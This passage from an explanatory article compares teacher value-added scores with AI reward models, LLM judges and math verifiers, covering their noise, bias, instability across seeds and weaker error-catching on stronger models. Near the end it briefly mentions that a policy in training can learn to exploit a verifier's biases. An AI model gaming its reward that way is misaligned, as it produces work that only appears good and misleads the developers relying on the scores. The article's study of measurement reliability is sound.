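where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the true effects on each test and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the scores. With the earlier example's reliability of 0.53 on both tests, two tests that agreed perfectly about teachers' true effects would still give scores that correlate at only 0.53. The top of Papay's range could therefore be noise. The bottom probably isn't, since an observed 0.15 would imply true effects that correlate at about 0.28. Even these sums may flatter the tests. A disruptive child can lower a class's marks on both, which raises the correlation without any agreement about the teaching.

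### Different regressions on the same test

Districts also choose what to control for. Kersting, Chen and Stigler (2013), in *Value-added Teacher Estimates as Part of Teacher Evaluations*, studied 3,651 fifth-grade mathematics teachers in a large Californian district. They classified each teacher as significantly above the district average, significantly below it, or neither. For the 2007 classes, they compared four regressions. The simplest controlled only for the previous year's mathematics and English scores, and the fullest added another year of scores and students' backgrounds.

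The four sets of teacher scores correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, yet 16% of teachers fell into different groups depending on which set was used. Small changes in scores hardly affect a correlation across thousands of teachers, but they can move a teacher near a cut-off into a different group.

Switching between any two of the four regressions moved 4% to 12% of teachers to a different group. Among teachers with four years of data, 30% changed group from one year to the next. So in this district, a new class mattered much more than the choice of controls. Kersting and colleagues suggest that the controls made less difference because students' scores in successive grades correlated at around 0.8, so one earlier test already contained most of what the extra controls could add. The choice of controls might matter more in a district with less stable test results.

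The study's largest figure needs careful interpretation because it comes from changing only the margin of error around each teacher's score, from one typical of 10 students to one typical of 50, while keeping the score fixed. The share of teachers who differed significantly from average rose from 24% to 55%, and 32% of teachers changed group. Under this grouping rule, "average" covers both teachers known to be near the middle and teachers about whom the district knows very little.

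Changing the comparison group has a bigger effect on the scores themselves. Models that compare teachers only with colleagues at the same school had much lower year-to-year correlations. These models use a school fixed effect, a separate constant for each school that removes whatever all its teachers have in common.

The earlier example, with a lasting variance of 0.0225 and an error variance of 0.02, shows why the correlations can fall. If 0.01 of the lasting variance lies between schools, removing it leaves 0.0125, and the expected correlation falls from 0.53 to 0.38 although the error hasn't changed. The error usually grows too, because a model with school effects can compare teachers at different schools only through the teachers who have moved between them, and these indirect links are imprecise. If the error variance rises to 0.03, the correlation falls to 0.29.

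The 0.01 could come from good schools raising their teachers' scores, or from good teachers being concentrated in certain schools, in which case including school effects removes real differences between teachers. The correlations don't show which explanation is right.

Koedel and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kane and Staiger used teachers' past value-added scores to predict the results of classes that principals then assigned to them at random. Adding school effects to the model made the predictions slightly better in mathematics and worse in reading. A model with student effects (a separate constant for each child) predicted poorly when fitted to the level of test scores. This is decent evidence against that student-effects model, but much weaker evidence on school effects, because the random assignment took place within schools and so revealed little about differences between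 them.

### Reward models trained on the same comparisons

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) gave the first careful demonstration for reward models in *Helping or Herding?*, where they changed almost nothing except the random seed. A seed is the number that fixes a computer's "random" choices, such as a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They pretrained five copies of a language model, T5, that differed only in their seeds. They then trained each copy five times on the same human judgements, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

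On new comparisons like those in their training data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, they agreed with people's choices between summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when the models chose the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time. This was true for both summaries and assistant dialogue, at every size tested.

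Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models agreed more often than chance. Eisenstein and colleagues also had the other reward models score each winner. Those with a different pretraining seed rated it much lower than the model that had picked it, which suggests the models were not just choosing among equally good responses. Some gap is inevitable, because a model tends to pick responses it overrates. But reward models that shared the picker's pretraining seed scored its choices higher than the rest did, apparently because they had inherited some of the same errors. The gap did not disappear as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

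This is called underspecification, which means that many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data. More comparisons of the same kind may not help, since the models already do about equally well on them. The reward models also disagreed more when a policy was trained against one of them, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak.

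Later work has found similar instability in newer models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on one preference dataset from a shared starting point and reports that the variance of their rewards for the same response averaged above 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of winning. Constant offsets between the models would be harmless, but they did not account for all of the variance.

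A benchmark average can hide how much scores on parts of the benchmark vary between training runs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) retrained a reward model with five seeds, and its overall benchmark score varied by only about 0.011. Its score on one part of the benchmark, which depends on subtle differences in preference, varied by 0.072.

A reward model's scores can also depend on the base model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across the ten, Llama-based models ranked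 words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the base models before any reward training, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did.

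*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) suggests instead that most of the bias came from the training data. In its experiments, models chose between two versions of an input that had different prefixes but the same response. The base models' preferences differed before reward training and were similar afterwards. The two studies' results could both be right. Preference data may override the base model's leanings only on the kinds of questions they cover, and they rarely include requests to name the greatest thing ever in one word. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies ran quite different tests.

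### Rewording the responses and the judge's instructions

A reward model can also rank two responses differently when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered prompts and responses from RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. They usually altered both responses in the same way, so any loss of style would affect both and shouldn't change which one scores higher.

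On ordinary chat, a conventionally trained reward model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% when the test examples were altered. Some alterations were adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code in the coding section, so this stress test doesn't predict how often the model errs in everyday use. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on chat and 11.8 on safety questions.

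The benchmark's mathematics section had a flaw. Every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one put it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, so it had evidently been relying partly on the format. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved its drop in accuracy on the altered chat examples, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 93.6% to 90.5%.

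A judge's verdict can depend on its instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two supposedly equivalent prompts on ten questions with two judges, and the majority verdict flipped in 5 of 20 cases. The sample is tiny, and when a judge is almost evenly split on a question, its majority verdict can flip by chance. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, which is arguably more than a change of wording.

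*JudgeSense* (2026) separates the effect of wording from a judge's random variation. It gave 25 judges 880 items under two wordings of the same request, and compared each judge's agreement across the wordings with its agreement with itself on an identical prompt. If a judge matched itself 90% of the time and matched across wordings 84% of the time, rewording would have lowered agreement by six points. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them by more than a threshold set for a practically meaningful effect. The subtraction can mislead when a judge is very noisy. One judge looked less sensitive to wording when it ran inside an agent program than when the researchers called it directly, because its agreement with itself had fallen sharply.

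The effect of a prompt depends heavily on the judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributed 8.7% of the variance in scores to the choice of judge, 1.2% to the prompting strategy, and 5.6% to the interaction between the two. On mathematics, the interaction accounted for 29.7% and the choice of judge for 22.2%. Some of the interaction may be due to one model, Gemma 27B, which was unusually harsh under the simplest prompt. But *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) also found that the effect of prompt format varied. With one pairing of a judge and a model being judged, changing the format moved the judge's accuracy measure by more than five percentage points, while changing the temperature moved it by at most 0.6. With a second pairing, the format effect differed in size and, on hard queries, in direction.

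Small changes often have little effect on scores. For 439 of 495 items in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), removing the list of valid scores from the prompt did not change whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's score agreed with the human score.

It is also unclear which prompt changes a good judge should ignore. Choi and colleagues made only trivial alterations because they argued that a fully rewritten prompt is a new instrument that needs its own test. By that standard, some reported sensitivity is not a flaw in the judge. *AgentJudgeBench* gives removing an instruction to "default to 1.0" as an example of a minor wording change that can shift results by one to five points. But that instruction tells the judge what to do when in doubt, so a judge that followed it should give different scores without it.

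### Two settings of one maths checker

Automatic answer checkers seem safer because they don't judge quality. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four of them by rewriting the reference answers to mathematics problems without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop. Because the rewritten answers were still correct, any rejection was the checker's mistake.

Two of the four were the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings. The default looks for answers written in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics, and the other looks for plain expressions. They gave different verdicts on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs, each consisting of an original answer and its rewrite.

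The headline figure makes the library look slightly worse than it is, because in 8,313 of the pairs the rewrite took a form that the plain setting isn't meant to handle, such as a set or an unreduced fraction. Xin's figures for each category imply that the two settings still disagreed on about 36% of the remaining pairs. Real models also produce these variants at different rates from the audit, so neither percentage predicts the error rate in training.

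Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default setting's wrong rejections. For example, the checker accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Running it on more problems would only repeat such mistakes. Published results can also depend on how answers are checked. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the method of extracting the answer can by itself shift scores on MATH, a common benchmark, by up to 10 points.

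### When disagreement means that a score is wrong

Disagreement on Xin's pairs proves that one of the settings is wrong, because the right verdict is known, but agreement would not have proved that both were right. Two other checkers in the audit disagreed on only 0.4% of the pairs that both could judge. The first tidies up the text of the answers and compares them, while the second tries an exact match, then a numerical one, then algebra. When Xin gave them answers that were wrong by exactly one, the first rejected them all, but the second accepted every one for which the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because it tolerates a relative error of one part in 10,000. Kersting and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own stable results, which might reflect a stable property of the test rather than of the teachers.

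Even without an answer key, an analyst can work out how much two scores would disagree through noise alone. The reliability calculation for Papay's tests and *JudgeSense*'s comparison of each judge with itself both provide this figure. If the scores disagree by no more than that, noise can explain the disagreement without any bias, although both scores may be too noisy to use.

If the two scores disagree by more than that, one may be wrong or they may measure different things. To find out which, the analyst needs an outcome that neither score was built from. Suppose teachers' scores on one reading test predict how well their students later follow a long argument, and scores on another predict the students' later vocabulary. Both then measure something real, and the district has to decide how much it values each. If the second set of scores predicted only results on the same test, the district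 would have good reason to drop them.

Some disagreements can't be settled by a later outcome, such as whether love or freedom is the greatest thing ever. Gupta and Joshi distinguish between a checker that misapplies its criterion and a criterion that was badly specified, and point out that a better checker fixes only the first problem. Developers have to decide what they want a reward model to reward before they can call either the Gemma or the Llama model wrong about such a question.

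## Bias from who is taught and what is graded

A value-added score can be stable from year to year and still be wrong. If a principal gives one teacher the most motivated children each autumn, her scores will be too high each summer, and extra years of data will only make the district more confident in the wrong number. A reward model that overrates cheerful prose has the same kind of fault. To find such an error, researchers have to change its suspected cause, by assigning the teacher different children or rewriting the same answer in a different tone.

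### Assignment as if at random

The lagged-score regression credits a teacher with whatever her class achieves beyond the prediction from earlier scores and background. This is fair only if, given those controls, schools assign children to teachers as if at random. In the notation of the value-added equation,

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{it}\mid Y_{i,t-1},X_{it},S_{it},j]=\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{it}\mid Y_{i,t-1},X_{it},S_{it}]$$

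so that once an analyst has the controls, knowing which teacher *j* a child has doesn't help to predict the error term.

Two fifth-graders may have the same fourth-grade score and the same background, though only one has a private tutor. This violates the assumption only if tutored children are more likely than similar children without tutors to end up with a particular teacher.

Principals don't assign students to teachers at random. Koedel and colleagues describe a survey in which Arizona principals said they considered how a child got on with particular teachers and classmates, and what the parents wanted. Districts don't usually record any of this, but an unrecorded trait biases value-added scores only to the extent that the controls fail to account for it. If the children of demanding parents already had high test scores in fourth grade, controlling for those scores partly adjusts for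 the parents' influence. The survey's designers concluded that purposeful assignment biases teachers' scores, although they hadn't estimated any value-added models.

### Fifth-grade teachers and fourth-grade gains

In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), Jesse Rothstein proposed a test of the assumption. A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what children learned in fourth grade, so if a value-added model shows fifth-grade teachers having apparent effects on fourth-grade gains, the children in different classes must already have differed in some way. Rothstein ran the test on three common models with data from North Carolina, and all three produced large apparent effects of this kind.

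The result alarmed people because it suggested that schools sort children by how quickly they are already improving. A teacher who keeps getting fast improvers will get credit for their improvement. Sorting by level of ability does little harm to a model of gains, since a child's level drops out when the analyst subtracts one year's score from the next.

The test can also fail when nothing is wrong with the scores, as Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, showed with algebra and simulations. Suppose a school assigns its fourth-graders at random, then sorts them into fifth-grade classes purely by their fourth-grade scores. Children with high fourth-grade scores tend to have made large gains that year, so fifth-grade teachers will appear to "affect" fourth-grade gains. But a regression that controls for the fourth-grade score has controlled for the only thing the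 school sorted on, and its estimates for the fifth-grade teachers are unbiased. (A simple gain-score model would be in more trouble, because a child who was lucky in fourth grade tends to gain less in fifth.)

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2016), in *Using Lagged Outcomes to Evaluate Bias in Value-Added Models*, found a different way for the test to go wrong. They simulated schools with tracks, such as honours and remedial classes, in which a whole track could have a good or bad year across all grades. Suppose the state test in 1995 happens to suit the honours curriculum. Sixth-grade honours teachers then look good, because their 1995 students scored well. The children who reach them in 1996 also have large past gains, because they were in fifth-grade honours in 1995. With no bias at all, regressing past gains on teachers' scores gives a coefficient of

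$$b' = \frac{\lambda\,\operatorname{Var}(\psi_t-\psi_{t-1})}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)}$$

where $\psi_t$ is the track's luck in year *t*, $\hat\mu$ is the estimated score and $\lambda$ is the factor that shrinks noisy scores towards the average. In the simulation it came to 0.7, when the naive reading of the test would call for 0. When Chetty and colleagues used the teachers' true effects, which only a simulation can supply, it was 0. An analyst could subtract the part due to tracks, but only by knowing how the shocks work, and the correction failed when the simulated analyst had this slightly wrong.

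Koedel and colleagues add that the test performs poorly in small samples, and that some of the sorting it detects is temporary and would average out over several years of a teacher's classes. They also relay a report that Rothstein has privately described the findings as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias. The test is still good evidence that schools sort children in ways connected with their past gains, but it doesn't show how much this sorting affects teachers' scores.

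### Teachers and height

A later placebo test used students' height, which teachers cannot affect. In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, Bitler, Corcoran, Domina and Penner (2019) applied ordinary value-added models to the heights of New York City students. The estimated teacher effects on height varied nearly as much as those on mathematics and reading.

Bitler and colleagues found that most of the variation in the height effects came from noise, not sorting. Noise alone can produce such variation. In the earlier worked example, one-year scores would have a standard deviation of 0.14 even if every teacher were identical. For height, a classroom shock might be a nurse measuring the students in one class with their shoes on.

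The study gives strong reason not to treat the raw spread of one year's scores as the spread of teachers' effects. It doesn't show that effects on test scores are also just noise, because teachers' test-based scores are moderately correlated from one year to the next, and noise doesn't repeat. The study is also only weak evidence that sorting is harmless, because principals have little reason to sort children by how fast they are growing but many reasons to sort them by behaviour or motivation.

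### Giving teachers different children

The most direct test is to assign children at random and see whether the scores still predict what happens. Researchers estimate teachers' scores from ordinary years, randomise the next year's classes, and fit

$$\Delta A_{i} = a + \beta\,\hat\mu_{j(i)} + \zeta_{i}$$

where $\Delta A_i$ is a student's gain and $\hat\mu_{j(i)}$ is the earlier score of the student's new teacher. If the scores are right on average, then a teacher who scored 0.10 higher than a colleague should produce gains 0.10 higher, and $\beta$ will be 1. Forecast bias is $1-\beta$.

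Thomas Kane worked on both of the main experiments of this kind and describes them in Education Next's *Climate Change and Value-Added*. Kane and Staiger's 2008 experiment, in which they also tried out school effects, involved 79 pairs of teachers in Los Angeles. The larger one, which Kane and others reported in 2013, involved 1,591 teachers in six districts. Koedel and colleagues give coefficients of 0.85 in mathematics and 0.99 in reading for the first experiment, and 1.04 in mathematics and 0.70 in reading for the second.

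None of the four estimates is statistically distinguishable from 1, but the experiments were too imprecise to rule out fairly large biases. Taken at face value, 0.70 means that a teacher whose score predicted an extra 0.10 in reading produced 0.07. Some schools didn't keep to the random assignments. Both experiments compared only teachers at the same school whose principal was willing to swap their classes, so they provide little evidence about schools where the principal would have refused. The 2013 study's scores also included other measures of teaching, although value-added had most of the weight.

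Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) gave up randomisation for a much larger sample, using 21 years of New York City school records to study what happened when teachers moved. Suppose a fourth-grade teacher with a high score leaves a school in 1995. That year's fourth-graders should do worse than the previous year's by the amount her score predicts if the score reflected her teaching, but results should hardly change if it reflected the children she was given. The researchers calculated teachers' scores without data from either year being compared, so that a lucky class couldn't raise both the score and the result. They estimated forecast bias at 2.6%, with an upper limit just under 10%.

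Unlike an experiment, this design requires the assumption that nothing else about the children changed at the same time as the staff. But it includes moves between schools, which the experiments left out.

They also linked the school records to tax returns, which showed family income, home ownership, retirement saving, the parents' marital status and the mother's age at the child's birth. Leaving these variables out of the regression biased the scores by only about 0.2%. Although the variables helped predict children's results, the usual controls already accounted for much of the variation in the variables themselves, and the rest had almost no relation to which teacher a child got.

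### The dispute with Rothstein

Rothstein repeated the teacher-moving study with data from North Carolina and found much the same result, but argued that the method hid some bias. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2017). The argument was partly about students' results as adults, but two of Rothstein's objections concerned forecast bias.

One was a new version of the placebo test. When a grade's teachers changed, their scores predicted a change in the children's results from the year before. The test assumed that the new teachers couldn't have caused this change, but Chetty and colleagues answered that some could have, because a teacher who moves up from fourth grade to fifth may have taught the same children the year before. In New York, leaving out teachers who had done so cut the coefficient on earlier results from 0.171 to 0.052, which was statistically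 indistinguishable from zero. The main estimate didn't change significantly.

The other objection was about missing data. Some teachers stay only a year or two, so 16% of the teacher observations in New York had no score from other years, and the original study dropped them. Rothstein estimated the missing scores instead, and the apparent bias grew. Chetty and colleagues showed by simulation that this method creates apparent bias even when the scores are missing at random. Where no scores were missing, they found no evidence of forecast bias in New York, North Carolina or Los Angeles. Rothstein considered those estimates too imprecise to be conclusive, but their standard error was only about 4 percentage points.

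The reply is weaker on family characteristics. In North Carolina, changes in staff also coincided with small changes in characteristics such as eligibility for subsidised lunches, and controlling for these reduced the coefficient from 93.3% to 89.8%. Chetty and colleagues respond only that New York showed no such pattern, which may be a real difference between the two places.

By the end, the two sides' estimates were close. Chetty and colleagues estimated that 95.7% of the differences between teachers' scores were causal, using a different version of the regression from the one that gave 2.6% bias. Rothstein's estimates were 93.3% after controlling for earlier results and 86.0% after also filling in missing scores. Chetty and colleagues argue that the choice between these estimates hardly affects whether a district would gain by using the scores, and on that narrow question they seem right.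 If forecast bias is 10%, the expected gain from selecting teachers by their scores is 10% smaller.

This has not produced agreement about whether districts should use the scores. *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models* (Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues, 2023), a review of 75 articles, cites an earlier survey in which scholars in economics, education and quantitative methods interpreted the evidence differently. Koedel and colleagues, who are economists, found the best studies compelling. They also warned that sorting could change once schools used the scores to judge people, so low bias in the research data does not guarantee low bias in later years.

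### What an average can hide

"95.7% causal" describes how well the scores predict teachers' effects on average, not how accurate each teacher's score is. The studies used scores that the researchers had already shrunk to allow for noise. With a reliability of 0.53, a raw score of +0.20 becomes a forecast of about +0.11. The forecast is unbiased if teachers with that raw score have an average effect of +0.11, even if some are at −0.05 and others at +0.30.

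Lasting bias can also be larger than the forecast figure suggests. Let *T* be a teacher's true effect and *B* the lasting bias from the children she tends to get. Once noise has been allowed for,

$$\beta=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Cov}(T,B)}{\operatorname{Var}(T+B)}$$

If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, as before, and bias is unrelated to them, a forecast bias of 2.6% means that *B* has a standard deviation of about 0.025, a sixth of that of the true effects. At 14%, the figure implied by Rothstein's 86.0%, it is 0.06, or two-fifths. The percentages are smaller than these fractions because forecast bias is a ratio of variances, which are squared standard deviations.

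The problem can be worse if bias and skill are related, as they would be if principals gave the hardest children to the strongest teachers. If *B* has a standard deviation of 0.10 and its covariance with skill is −0.01, the numerator and denominator are both 0.0125, so $\beta$ is 1. An experiment would then find no forecast bias, even though about a third of teachers would have scores that were permanently wrong by more than 0.10.

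Nobody knows whether real schools are like this. Chetty and colleagues distinguish forecast bias from "teacher-level bias", the gap between each teacher's expected score and true effect, and say that their design doesn't estimate teacher-level bias. Rothstein estimated it by making assumptions about its structure. A district can use the estimate of forecast bias to judge whether a policy will help on average, but a teacher contesting a dismissal needs an estimate of teacher-level bias.

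### The same problem in a response

Just as students aren't randomly assigned to teachers, length and tone aren't randomly distributed across an AI system's answers. A capable model may write answers that are both longer and more accurate, so a reward model that scores long answers higher may be overrating length or correctly rewarding accuracy.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined a small open reward model with a regression much like a value-added model. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in a public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted

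$$r(t_i)=\alpha_i+\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,t_i(\tau)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each prompt has its own constant $\alpha_i$, so the regression compares only answers to the same prompt, just as a school fixed effect compares only teachers at the same school. On a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2, harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones whose other labels were the same, and eloquent texts scored 0.81 points higher than plain ones.

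The coefficient for eloquence isn't necessarily a bias. Eloquent answers may also be clearer, and the coefficient will include the effect of any clarity that the 19 labels miss, just as a teacher's score can include the effect of a tutor's work.

Developers can check for this bias by scoring the same answer twice with one feature changed. Schools have no equivalent, because they can't teach the same child fifth grade twice. This method is the counterpart of random assignment, and in principle it is better, because each answer serves as its own comparison. When Revel and colleagues rewrote texts from the dataset and scored them again, a more positive tone often made the reward model's preferences match people's less well. Wu and colleagues' altered benchmark was a broader test of the same type.

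The weak point is the edit. A language model asked to make an answer more cheerful may also make it longer or drop a qualification, and then the test no longer isolates tone. How serious this is depends on the feature:

- **Position.** A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Swapping them changes nothing about either answer, so this is as clean as an experiment gets. Reward models that score each answer separately can't have this bias.
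- **Length.** Adding real content improves an answer, so a tester should add padding or repetition. If the score rises, the scorer is overrating length.
- **A judge's own writing.** No simple edit turns one model's answer into another's while keeping its quality. *RewardBench 2* detected its slight own-model preference by comparing reward models with one another instead.
- **Mathematical notation.** Here an edit can be provably harmless. Gupta and Joshi report that the four checkers in Xin's audit accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

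Notation also affects grading in ordinary use. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected. The audit found that 38.5% of them were correct, and that most often these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

A counterpart to the placebo test is to submit an answer that cannot deserve a good mark. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers gave judges "answers" that were just a single symbol or a stock opening for a piece of reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These judges are all old now, but the test is easy to repeat on new ones.

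The arguments about teachers suggest two precautions with these tests. The height study shows that a placebo effect can be mostly noise, so a tester should first measure how often the judge's verdict changes on an identical input. Rothstein's test went wrong when the same shock entered both sides of the regression, and something similar could happen if one model both labelled the features and scored the answers. A text that it wrongly labelled as eloquent might also get a higher score because of the same error.

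### A stronger model under the same verifier

Even a careful measurement of a verifier's errors can go out of date. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model check solutions from all 15 without seeing the correct answers. They measured the true positive rate, the share of correct solutions that a verifier accepts, and the true negative rate, the share of wrong solutions that it rejects.

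Verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions as the models writing them got stronger. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a strong model that makes an early mistake tends to reason consistently from it, so its solution looks good. A separate model that searched the solutions for surface-level errors found fewer in those from stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B may share some misconceptions because they come from the same family, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern.

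Suppose the same verifier filters solutions from a weak model and a strong model, accepting 90% of correct solutions from each. The weak model is right 40% of the time and the verifier rejects 68% of its mistakes, so filtering reduces the share of wrong solutions from 60% to 35%. The strong model is right 80% of the time, but the verifier rejects only 17% of its mistakes. Filtering is then almost useless, because it reduces the share of wrong solutions only from 20% to 19%.

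This also distorts comparisons between models. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's success rate was 10.3 percentage points below that of the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points. Someone who saw only the filtered results would think the two models were nearly equal.

Verifiers rejected correct solutions more often on hard problems, partly because they tended to work out their own answer, get it wrong, and reject solutions that didn't match it. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers in this study rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A model that improves by solving harder problems therefore gets less credit than it deserves. Giving every model the same prompts doesn't remove this bias, because the models differ in which of those prompts they can solve.

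A policy gets stronger during training, so its verifier may well get worse at catching its mistakes. But Zhou and colleagues compared different finished models rather than following one model through training. Gupta and Joshi cite a learned reward model for individual reasoning steps that lost accuracy as training went on, but they call the decline a hypothesis for checkers with a reference answer. They note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. A policy can also learn to exploit a verifier's biases, which would make old measurements even less accurate.

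### Mistakes in the answer key

A reference answer protects against some of these problems if it is correct. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of graded reasoning steps.

Experts' answers to new problems can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists and asked for numerical answers that would be hard to guess, so that no judge was needed. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and computing tools, got 49 of the 50 right. Its initial score was lower because several more of its answers disagreed with the key. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

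Errors in an answer key lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, and they account for a larger share of the strong model's answers that are marked wrong. Suppose 6% of the key is wrong and no model's wrong answers match the key's. A model that is right half the time will be marked wrong on 53% of the problems, and errors in the key will cause about one in eighteen of those marks. A model that is right 98% of the time will be marked wrong on nearly 8%, and errors in the key will cause about three-quarters of those marks.

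Human preference data may contain similar errors. In 26% of pairs, Revel and colleagues' reward model preferred the answer that people had rejected. An earlier version, not yet trained on the dataset, had also disagreed with the human choice on most of these pairs. Where both versions disagreed with it, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time. Some of the human labels were probably mistakes, but two language models can also share preferences that people don't have, and an expert can't check a choice between two chat replies by redoing a calculation.

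Rechecking only the answers that a model got "wrong" can bias its score upward. Correcting the key on those problems can only raise the score, while a wrong answer that matches a wrong key goes unnoticed. The risk is small in *TheoPhysEval* because two people or machines rarely arrive at the same wrong number by accident, but such matches would often occur on a multiple-choice test with four options.

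## What happens when the highest scores are selected

A district that pays bonuses to its top-scoring teachers and a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 16 responses both use only the highest scores. A very high score can come from real quality, a lucky error or both, so the teachers and responses selected tend to have errors in their favour. Their scores will therefore be too high on average, even if the scoring method is unbiased.

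### The wrong side of average

Some districts treat "below average" as a separate category, so it matters how often noise puts a teacher in the wrong half. If true effects *T* and errors *E* are independent and both follow bell curves, we can plot each teacher as a point, with $T/\sigma_T$ on the horizontal axis and $E/\sigma_E$ on the vertical. Both quantities have a standard deviation of 1, so the cloud of points is round, and a teacher is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre.

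Teachers who are truly above average lie to the right of the vertical axis. Teachers who score above average lie to one side of a second line through the centre, along which $T+E=0$. The angle $\varphi$ between the two lines satisfies

$$\cos\varphi=\frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}}=\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

The misplaced teachers are in the two opposite wedges between the lines. Each wedge takes up $\varphi$ of the full circle's $2\pi$, so

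$$P(\text{wrong side})=\frac{2\varphi}{2\pi}=\frac{\arccos\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}{\pi}$$

At the one-year reliability of 0.53 from the earlier example, the angle is 43 degrees and noise misplaces 24% of teachers. With three years of data and a reliability of 0.77, noise misplaces 16%. Reducing this to 5% would require a reliability of 0.98, or about 35 years of classes.

Most of these mistakes involve teachers near the middle. A teacher who scores one standard deviation below average has a 14% chance of being truly above average, and one who scores two standard deviations below has a 2% chance. Penalising everyone in the bottom half will therefore lead to many more of these mistakes than penalising only very low scorers.

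### What a reward model's accuracy implies

The same formula applies to reward models, which developers usually evaluate by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the better response higher. For two responses, the difference in true quality has twice the variance of a single response's quality, and the difference in error has twice the variance of a single error. The ratio between them is unchanged, and so is the angle. If *a* is the accuracy, then

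$$a = 1-\frac{\arccos\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}{\pi},\qquad \text{reliability}=\cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derived this relationship as an integral and solved it numerically.

| Pairwise accuracy | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.35 |
| 76% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

A reward model that picks the better response 76% of the time is therefore about as reliable as one year of a teacher's value-added scores in the example.

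The conversion assumes that quality and error follow bell curves and are unrelated, that errors have the same spread for all responses, and that the two errors in a pair are independent. It also assumes that the pairs are a random sample of the responses the developer will choose between. Benchmarks often pair a good answer with an obviously bad one, which raises accuracy without making the model better at separating similar answers.

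The labels must also be free of errors, and human labels aren't. If annotators picked the worse response one time in ten, at random, a reward model with a true accuracy of 76% would agree with them 71% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues' largest reward models agreed with people on 71.4% of summaries. That converts to a reliability of 0.39 if those people were always right, and to about 0.55 if they were wrong one time in ten.

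### Small schools at both ends of the ranking

So far every teacher's score has been equally noisy. When some scores are noisier than others, the noisiest ones fill the extremes.

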